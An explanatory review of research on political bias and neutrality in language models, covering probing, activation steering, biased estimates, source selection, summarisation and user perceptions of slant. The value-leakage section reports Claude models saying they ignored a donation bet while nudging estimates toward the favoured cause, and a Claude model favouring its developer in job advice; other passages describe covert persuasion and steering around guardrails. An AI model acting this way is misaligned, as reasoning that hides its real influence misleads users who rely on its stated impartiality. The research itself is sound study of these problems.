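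Such a tilt matters more if it changes what people think. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbot summaries influenced readers' opinions even though nobody had designed them to persuade. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with a chatbot instructed to persuade covertly, found only a small effect, though possibly enough to matter in a close election.

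### Reading and changing the model's own side

Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activity of Ministral, Qwen and Muse because anyone can download those models. They trained a probe to tell whether the user's stated position matched the model's own side. On policy questions, the probe was right about Ministral 88 percent of the time, against a baseline of 53 percent. Ministral's replies to these questions largely followed the user, but its internal activity still contained information about its own side.

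To check that the probe wasn't just detecting whether a statement sounded left-wing, Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on four subject areas and tested them on the fifth. The probes still worked, even between software and public policy, which political slant can't explain. They also worked across framings. The probes may still have detected which answer is more conventional or, as the researchers acknowledge, something about the model's general assistant persona.

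The researchers then steered the model. To find a direction for steering, they took the average activity when the user's position matched the model's side and subtracted the average when it didn't. They pushed the activity along this direction, against the model's own side, at two layers of the network. At full strength, the push was three times the gap between the two averages.

In the hypothetical framing, this steering moved Qwen's average from +1.29 (on its own side) to −1.76 (on the other side). Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. Steering at half the strength had an intermediate effect. In another version, the researchers steered only the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user, and the replies moved towards the user's view.

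In one control, pushing the model equally hard in a random direction didn't reverse the replies, so the effect is not just a result of disturbing it. In another, deleting the original direction left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues think this is because the model stores the same information in more than one place. Another possibility is that the model doesn't normally rely on this direction when it gives advice. The steering results show that the direction can change advice, but not that it usually does.

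The same push left advocacy close to full strength in all three models. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that a model forms a judgement about the user's position in every framing, and that its output policy determines when that judgement affects the reply. The advocacy test only weakly supports this. The researchers steered only requests to argue against the model's own side, and the push was meant to remove the model's disagreement with the requested argument. But the models were already making that argument about as strongly as the scale can record, so even a successful push could barely have raised the score. A better test would be to push towards disagreement and see whether the argument weakened.

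"Unchanged" also slightly overstates the result for Qwen, whose own influence in advocacy rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The researchers steered only one reply in each pair, so that reply must have moved nearly a full point towards Qwen's own side.

Muse shows the clearest gap between its forced choices and its neutral advice, but the internal evidence is weakest for it. In a simulation where the probe decided when to steer, Muse's probe caught 51 percent of the disagreements with users and gave false alarms 34 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 26 percent for Ministral's. The study therefore offers little internal confirmation that Muse holds a strong position while it gives neutral advice.

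Steering at full strength garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and the researchers excluded those. Steering at half strength left 96 percent of the replies usable and shifted them in the same direction, so it provides better evidence for Ministral. None of the internal tests covers Grok, GPT or Claude.

Other limits apply to the whole study. Each framing used a single English template, every user who wanted help said which way they leaned, and each conversation ended after one reply. Models did all the scoring. The two judge models' stance scores correlated at 0.98, but nobody compared them with human ratings.

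### Values in estimates and random choices

A model's preferences can also affect tasks that don't ask for a view. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate and mentioned a bet. If the number was above a threshold, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its answer would send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

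The researchers calculated bias as 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5). Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90 percent of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, with 58 percent of its estimates doing so.

Some models stated this openly. A small Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for a number that would support the good cause. But the Claude models usually wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, called 48 million its honest answer, revised that to 41 million and finally gave 36 million. A user who believed the reasoning would think the estimate was unbiased.

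Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to choose at random. In their prompts, friends who couldn't agree on a weekend plan asked the model to pick between two activities without applying any preferences. Across 100 activities, GPT-5.5's choices correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked each one. When the model could look up the current time to randomize its choice, the correlation fell only to 0.53, partly because it often decided which activity the number pointed to after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less to interpret, the correlation was 0.14.

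In a test closer to ordinary advice, a user with an offer of a better-paid but less interesting job asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's replies cited a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, compared with 15 percent when the user already worked at Anthropic. The model's summary of the paper was also more favourable to leaving the current job when Anthropic had made the offer. Each reply might look helpful on its own, because the bias is in which research the model includes and how it describes it.

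Several tests found no such effect. GPT models didn't favour OpenAI in the job test or in questions about whether the AI bubble would burst, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 chose activities without detectable bias when they had the maximum time to reason. The Claude.ai system prompt often greatly reduced the bias in the donation test.

None of these tasks involves party politics, and the researchers developed most of them by looking for cases where Claude showed a bias. The results are therefore poor evidence of how common the problem is or which developer's models have it worst. A low score is ambiguous, since GPT may keep its values out of its answers or may just have a weaker preference about the donation. The results are relevant to political neutrality because they show that a model's answers can consistently favour one outcome even when it states that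 it is being impartial.

### Writing about, choosing and summarising politics

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* looked for a comparable problem in political writing. Phan, Kim and colleagues asked models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and a judge compared the framing and rhetoric of the two replies. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent for consistency and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 percent, although both scored about 90 percent on even-handed help. In one pair, GPT-5.5 listed many harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements.

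The subjects in a pair aren't exact equivalents, so some differences in tone may be justified. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, the framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about as much. The instructions seem to have made the models more cautious with both sides.

A model could also show a lean without stating an opinion when it chooses what someone reads. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news stories about 3,855 events. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names, so models were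 more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name.

The skew could reflect a political lean or a judgement about which outlets are reliable, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Smaller models tended to choose about equally among the three kinds of outlet.

Telling the models not to be biased towards any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that an instruction to be neutral didn't always reduce a chatbot's preference for itself over a rival. Hiding the source seems to work better. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different models, and the labels affected the grades. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers.

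When a model ranks items for a particular person, its choices may reflect that person's politics more than a hidden lean of its own. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), models reordered videos on a single topic for users with partisan viewing histories. For strongly right-wing histories, they moved strongly right-wing videos up and left-wing ones down, and for strongly left-wing histories they did roughly the reverse. The prompt included an instruction to personalise the ranking but no mention of partisan content.

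Summaries don't show one consistent lean either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarise together. Google's Gemma-3 models produced summaries with up to 66 percent right-leaning content, while small Qwen2.5 models leaned left. Every model gave centrist views less than their one-third share. Models usually lean left on questionnaires, but a shared left-wing lean would not produce this pattern.

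Uneven coverage can also have non-political causes. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models under-represented people who spoke in the middle of European Parliament debates and speakers of less widely used languages. A party could lose coverage because of its place in the speaking order.

The largest of these studies, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), found that summaries mostly became more neutral than the original articles. The researchers collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Comet. About 95 percent of summaries of neutral articles stayed neutral. The browsers reduced the slant of 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. Most of the difference between left and right came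 from Edge, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

All three browsers toned down articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them, with average rates of 41 and 23 percent. For articles about Democrats, the rates were nearly equal, at 35 percent for favourable articles and 33 percent for hostile ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how the original articles express support and hostility. For example, a model that repeats reported criticism but removes a writer's praise would treat the two kinds of article differently without favouring a party.

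The effect on readers also depends on the number of each kind of article. The sample had 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 835 favourable to them. At those rates, each browser toned down about 950 hostile articles and 344 favourable ones on average. A Republican politician could fairly object that the browsers toned down favourable articles at a higher rate, even though the summaries were less hostile to Republicans overall than the articles were.

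## Studies of internal representations before and after tuning

A neutral reply doesn't show what a model computed before writing it, but researchers can examine that computation if the developer has released the model for download. If the developer has also released the base model, researchers can check whether alignment training removed, hid or created a political lean.

### Reading a preference when the model declines to answer

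A language model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. A probe estimates a property of the text from these numbers. To build one, researchers give the model texts with known labels, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, and record the hidden state for each text at one layer. They then look for weights, one per number, that make the weighted sum high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones. They test the probe on tweets that weren't used to set the weights.

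In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used probes to get around refusals. They asked models which of two words was more positive. Mistral 7B, for example, would compare emotions such as "happy" and "sad" but declined to compare countries. The researchers therefore trained probes only on harmless comparisons: moral and immoral actions, pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. They then applied the probes to the models' hidden states for left-wing and right-wing ideologies, because a model produces these states even when it refuses to answer.

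If a model associated neither side more strongly with positive words, left-wing ideologies would win about half the comparisons. They won 59.6 percent in Mistral 7B, 73.2 percent in Llama 2 7B, and more than half in 12 of the 13 models. They also won 71.3 percent in GPT-J, a base model, so the association doesn't depend on alignment training. The exception was a copy of GPT-J trained further on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board, where they won 44.7 percent.

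These models are now old, and a positive association is weak evidence of a political preference. The researchers took their lists of ideologies from GPT-4 and checked them by hand. If a right-wing list included fascism, the left would more often have the more positive associations, whatever the model associated with ordinary conservatism. A model can also learn that people write about an ideology in hostile terms and still not favour the other side when it gives advice.

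### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Later studies trained probes on politics directly. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small tuned models to write as each of 552 American politicians, then used the models' internal activity to predict how conservative each politician's voting record was. The best probes ranked politicians left out of their training with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the voting scores. Without further training, combinations of these probes also ranked 400 news outlets from left to right, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

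Researchers call the weights of such a probe a direction because the weights define a line along which hidden states become more conservative or more liberal. Steering moves the hidden state along that line while the model writes. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding three times the direction changes the hidden state to (3.8, 3.4) and the score to 5. The model then continues writing from the altered state, and researchers check whether its text changes.

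Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress and found a partisan direction in the hidden states of the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right only 64.4 percent of the time. The figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the hidden states probably contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

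Tam then steered the model as it continued 150 sentence openings. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right, and that the policy would mean health insurance for every American when steered left. It also invented quotations from real politicians. Steering did not always shift the text in the expected direction. When steered left, the model wrote that Barack Obama had called expanding the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, and it criticised the repeal of Obamacare whether steered left or right.

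### The same prompts before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the same direction to compare the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts about contested issues, historical events, science and everyday topics such as cooking.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

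The opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes" had the highest base score. The base model continued in the foundation's own voice, with "the principles of free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom". The tuned model began "The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank based in the United States", then listed its positions. Tam found the same contrast on the other political prompts.

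A single score combines everything that separates the two parties' tweets, so Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the score down. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a few of them. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

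Tam identified five features with recognisable policy content, including progressive advocacy and attacks on President Biden. All five were zero on all 84 prompts in the tuned model. Tam stresses that they were absent rather than weakened, but this autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input, so a weakened feature ranked 65th would also be recorded as zero. The policy features were rarely active in the base model too. The two that Tam describes in detail were active on seven prompts between them, and three of those prompts were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

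Tam got more direct evidence by steering both models along single features on 12 prompts. The table shows the results at the greatest steering strength with the opening "DEI programs in the federal government are".

| Push | Change in score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | "not only a good idea, they are the law" | "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion" |
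| Feature for attacks on Biden | +1.46 | "a joke" | Same opening |
| Feature for progressive advocacy | −1.28 | "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity" | Same opening |

The tuned model mentioned "systemic barriers" after the progressive push but still described the programs without arguing for them. The scores changed by several times the difference between the average scores of Democratic tweets (−0.086) and Republican tweets (0.080).

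Tam reports that the score moved equally in both models and concludes that the tuned model's representations still respond to steering. But the arithmetic guarantees equal movement. In the two-number example, adding 3 to the first number raises the score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 in any model, whatever the hidden state was. Measuring the score several layers later would be more informative. If the push had faded by then in the tuned model but not in the base model, the layers in between would be cancelling it. If it was still there, the disconnection would have to be nearer the output.

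### Is the neutrality a mask?

Tam concludes that alignment training leaves partisan structure inside the model but disconnects it from the output, so the model only appears neutral. The steering results support this better than the comparison of base and tuned scores does, because Tam trained the probe on the tuned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning. Those scores could vary more for reasons unrelated to party.

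The prompt format may also have narrowed the tuned model's range. Its replies in *The Neutral Mask* read like an assistant's answers, so Tam probably gave it the openings in a chat format, in which every prompt ends with the same marker. Hidden states taken at that marker would be more alike even if tuning had not changed how the model represents politics. A researcher could separate the effects of format and tuning by training a probe on each model and giving both models the prompts in both formats.

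The tuned model's scores are also hard to interpret. They averaged 0.169, about twice the score of a typical Republican tweet, although the text was neutral. Tam traced part of this offset to a feature for numbered lists, citations and formal language. Of the 20 tweets used to interpret the feature, 18 were by Republicans, so a numbered list of arguments scores as slightly Republican. Another 0.114 of the offset comes from a constant in the autoencoder, which Tam attributes to the average position of congressional tweets. But the average of all the tweets must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, which is too low to explain the constant.

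The tuned model stayed neutral when Tam steered it along a feature for partisan attacks, which suggests that its neutrality is fairly robust. Yet the same model did produce partisan text when steered in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam describes that earlier steering as a way around the model's guardrails. It may have worked where the later attempts failed because it used the whole partisan direction, which combines many features, rather than a single feature.

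*The Amplifying Mirror* set the strength of each push at 15 to 30 percent of the hidden state's length, while *The Neutral Mask* used fixed amounts, so a reader can't tell which pushes were stronger. The earlier outputs read like continuations of a news article, not like an assistant's replies, and a tuned model may keep to its trained neutrality mainly when the prompt looks like a conversation. *The Neutral Mask* included the whole direction as a control, but its examples of steered text come only from steering single features. Examples from that control would show whether the tuned model resists the whole direction when answering as an assistant.

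Stronger steering methods have changed the political views that tuned models express. Kim and colleagues steered up to 96 attention heads (the parts of each layer that combine information from different words) and produced more liberal or more conservative statements. But they started each reply with "I believe that", which prevented the model from declining to answer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering 256 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the total, reliably shifted its answers on a political compass test.

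Such interventions show that a model can produce partisan text, but not that it was suppressing a partisan preference beforehand. They can shift a model's output either left or right, and the model can't have been suppressing a preference for both.

### Representing a view and holding it

A model needs to represent both parties' views to write a good both-sides answer. Kim and colleagues show this within a single essay by applying one of their probes to each word as Mistral 7B wrote about immigration. The reading was liberal where the model presented the case for immigration and conservative where it presented the case against. The probe apparently tracked whose argument the model was stating, so a strong partisan reading in the middle of a balanced essay is not a sign that the model favors that side.

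Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied the tuned Llama 3.1 8B that Tam used. They placed 9,493 common words on two internal scales, one from liberal to conservative and one from bad to good. Without a role instruction, positions on the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). When they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" (correlation 0.75), and when they told it to respond as a conservative Republican, words closer to "conservative" did (0.79).

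The model therefore has both sets of associations available, and a one-sentence instruction determines which it uses. Calling either set the model's hidden view would be arbitrary. The model's behaviour without an assigned role is better evidence of a lean, and on this test it favoured neither side.

Another test by Kozlowski and colleagues gave a different result. They trained probes to recognise true statements and acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples, such as the genre of a film or lying to a supervisor. When they applied the probes to controversial statements with no role assigned to the model, the probes classified most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable. Accuracy could explain part of this result, because some of the factual topics, including climate change and election fraud, have answers that favour one side. Accuracy is a weaker explanation for the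 moral questions, which included abortion and gun ownership.

The model's replies were consistent with the probe results. When Kozlowski and colleagues asked direct questions or stated a plan, the tuned model tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Tam found the same model neutral on every political sentence opening. The model can complete an opening such as "The Heritage Foundation promotes" with a description, but answering "Is it true that...?" requires a judgment, so it may be neutral on fewer kinds of request than Tam's prompts suggest. The moral results call for some caution because Kozlowski and colleagues counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge.

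### A lean that appears after tuning

If tuning only hid an existing lean, the base model should have it too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of base and tuned models for leans toward one country over another. They measured choices between two answers and did not probe hidden states. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably.

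The researchers swapped the order and roles of the countries. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers to the two questions usually pointed to different countries, as a real preference requires. Their score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China, so 0 means no preference. These are the results for the Chinese companies' models in English:

| Model | Base model | Tuned model |
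|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only model that ended clearly in favour of China. The three Western models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side, but that pattern by itself could be chance (p = 0.125).

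Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in the training that follows the base model, but they concede that tuning may only make an existing bias measurable. This is a serious possibility, because option letters strongly influenced the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested. A base model that followed the letters and ignored the scenario would look neutral in Bladon and Bent's test, because they averaged over both orders of the options. Tam's base model took sides freely when it could complete a sentence, but it might have shown no lean in a two-option test.

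Qwen's preference for China also weakened when it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Its final picks were split almost evenly between China and the other country, though its probabilities at that point still favoured China at odds of about 2.3 to 1. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible roughly halved the original preference.

Tuning could suppress one lean and add another because raters may reward different things on different topics. In the earlier voting-age example, raters who disagreed about the two positions ranked the hedge second, so the model learned to hedge. On a border dispute between two countries, the same raters might see two replies that each take a side, with no hedge to choose. If slightly more of them prefer the reply that favours their own country, training rewards taking that side.

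A small majority of raters could produce a large shift. Under the formula from that example, the shift in log-odds equals ln(p/(1 − p))/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer the favoured reply and β sets how strongly tuning keeps the model near its starting behaviour. With β at 0.05, a share of 54 percent would be enough to produce the 3.06 rise in Qwen's score. Nothing is known about Alibaba's raters or settings, so this calculation only illustrates a possible effect.

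For party politics, there is evidence that the lean starts before tuning. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, whose developer has published its training data. Across eight policy areas, the base model already leaned in much the same direction as the tuned versions. The training text skewed left at every stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the base model's main training data and by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for tuning, although the example answers contained less political material overall.

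The tuning data could therefore have strengthened a lean that the base model already had. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in OLMo 3's arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. Preferences that persisted when the scenario changed came mostly from the base model, while tuning mainly added preferences that depended on the wording.

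### Telling knowledge from preference

A probe's labels limit what it can reveal. One trained on congressional tweets learns whatever separates the parties' tweets, including their favourite topics, their style and which party was attacking the president. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix several political concepts together, so they probe several dimensions. More dimensions would describe a model's political knowledge better, but they wouldn't show which position the model favours. A probe for that should use the model's own choices as labels, as Pradhan and colleagues' probes of models giving advice do.

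Knowledge and preference also predict different results when researchers intervene:

| Test | Knowledge of both parties only | A preference kept out of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the political direction | Describes the parties less accurately; forced choices don't become more even | Forced choices become more even |
| Push equally hard left and right | Text becomes partisan at about the same strength each way | Text becomes partisan sooner on one side |
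| Compare the default state with assigned roles | About midway between liberal and conservative | Closer to one role |
| Train a probe on the model's choices and test it on new topics | Near chance | Predicts the side the model picks |

These predictions assume that the direction captures most of what matters, but Tam's results cast doubt on this. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam removed the partisan direction from the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and had it continue the same openings. The description of Bernie Sanders became bland and factual. But the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", a conservative framing, and wrote that repealing Obamacare would lead to "a public health crisis", a liberal one. Tam suggests that other directions may also carry partisan information, or that later layers may restore what the experiment removed. The remaining slant pointed both ways,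 so it doesn't look like one consistent preference. Removing the direction from both the base and the tuned model, then giving them forced choices, would better test whether either version favours a side.

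## Arguments and user studies: whether declining to take a side is neutral

Even a model that favors no side would need a way to decide which questions to stay out of and what to write instead of an opinion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no such choice is fully neutral, so developers can only approximate neutrality. In user studies, people often rate balanced replies as fair, but a reply that seems fair can still change what they think.

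### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Part of the argument comes from political philosophy. Neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. Moderation is a political position too, so choosing the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, and doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can confirm that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and other people's intentions are hard to know.

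The rest of the argument is technical. People write the training text and rate the replies, so their biases can end up in the model. Replies also vary, so a model that is balanced on average will still give some users a slanted answer.

The point about moderation is a good objection to a model that recommends a compromise, but a both-sides answer recommends nothing. And a model could be neutral even if nobody could prove it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A developer can aim to favour neither side and still release a model that shifts more people towards one side than the other. Fisher and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

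### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality in a single reply, across everything one system does, or across all the systems people can use. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

| Level | Approximation | Example | Rated weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | The model declines to discuss a law | Usefulness, user control |
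| One reply | Avoidance | Asked how much of a budget schools should get, the model gives the ages of schoolchildren | Clarity, user control |
| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views of a law | Safety, clarity |
| One reply | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Users in liberal and conservative states get the same help with registering to vote | User control |
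| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Many systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The inclusion of reflective neutrality is also surprising, since most researchers would call it sycophancy and consider it a fault.

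A model can be neutral in individual replies but not across them. For example, refusing to discuss a candidate looks neutral on its own, but a model that refuses only for one party's candidate is biased.

A refusal is easy to understand and contains no slanted argument, but it gives the user no information. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that could fail to learn its rights. A both-sides answer is more informative, but it takes longer to read, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. It can also make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. Some both-sides answers are hardly more useful than a refusal. One sample reply from Fisher and colleagues, "Republicans support this law, but Democrats don't", gives no reasons for either position.

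### The case for reticence

One argument for keeping a model's opinions out of its replies is that a popular chatbot that favors one side could push a very large number of people in the same direction. A newspaper columnist influences only some readers, and other columnists disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the term "manufactured consensus" for chatbots' influence on users' opinions, which users may not notice.

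One answer is competition among models with different political leanings. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal, so users had little choice. That may be changing, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 mostly picked opposite parties in Convovo's election test. But people who choose a model for its politics may hear only what they already believe.

Another argument for declining to take a side is that users should reach their own judgement. This supports both-sides answers better than refusals, because people need arguments and facts to judge with. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change it. Fisher and colleagues also note that some people want a model with opinions and may see attempted neutrality as censorship.

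Reticence also makes sense where reasonable people disagree and nobody can show which view is best. This argument requires a way to tell such questions from ones with a settled answer.

### The case against

Deciding which questions are contested, and which positions deserve space, is a political judgement. Stray and colleagues suggest basing it on what the population believes. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population would have its position included. This takes some discretion away from developers, but someone still has to choose the population and the number of positions. The rule would also be more likely to include a widespread false belief than a new idea with few supporters.

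Balance can also misstate the evidence. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives an extreme example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. The usual answer is to reserve balance for questions of value. Stray and colleagues would apply it to whether carbon taxes are a good idea, but not to whether the climate is changing. They admit that most controversies mix facts with values, and expect readers to rate misleading replies lower. They haven't tested this expectation, and readers who already believe a false claim have little reason to object to it.

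The objection that neutrality favours the status quo is strongest against refusals. If a model refuses to discuss the voting age, the law stays as it is and its critics lose a chance to be heard. A both-sides answer at least presents the critics' case. Stray and colleagues add that equal treatment gives a small group more weight than its numbers would. They also argue that openly favouring the weaker side would drive others away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The argument about numbers doesn't apply to a large group with little power, however, and the researchers accept that equal weight may sometimes be wrong.

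Finally, a concealed position is harder to correct than a stated one. If a model says it supports votes at 16, a user can discount its advice and a journalist can report its view, but neither may notice if it only chooses better arguments for one side. Disclosure may not protect users much, though. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had people talk to chatbots with a deliberate political slant. Those who recognised the slant changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. But the groups were small, and noticing a slant during a conversation isn't the same as learning about it beforehand. Disclosure would still help auditors and journalists even if it did nothing for users.

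### Who sees a slant

The largest study of perceived slant is by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the replies head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 assessments.

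*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, a fourfold difference. In a later round covering models released by late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models.

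The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. Stray and colleagues cite the hostile media effect, a well-established finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against their side. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left slant, but it would lead Democrats to see a right slant.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. This reduced perceived slant, most of all among Republicans, who had also perceived the most slant. People trusted the new replies more and were modestly more willing to use the model. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to replies scored as unslanted. That comparison is weaker evidence than the results of the neutrality instruction, because unslanted replies may also have been better written.

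The neutral replies used more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". They could also differ in substance. Harrison describes an Alibaba model that argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a neutral reply from a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions. Readers may have responded to the arguments, the cautious vocabulary, or both. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding the cautious words to a one-sided reply and removing them from a balanced one. If the words alone reduced perceived slant, a developer could improve its model's ratings without making the model fairer.

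Hall objects to Anthropic and OpenAI using their own models as graders and reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from people's. Human ratings aren't necessarily the right standard, but a developer that wants people in both parties to trust its model can't rely on a grader whose ratings differ from theirs.

### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues base their definition of neutrality on trust from both sides. They score each side's approval of a reply from 0 to 1, then discard the reply if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. Of the remaining replies, they consider the one with the most equal scores the most neutral. They call this standard maximum equal approval. A refusal that scored 0.40 with both sides would be discarded if an essay scored 0.68 and 0.69, even though the refusal's scores are more equal.

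To test the idea, the researchers took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. They collected replies from five models and had one of them, GPT 5.4, also write an argument for each side and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one reply on each issue.

| Reply | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
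|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

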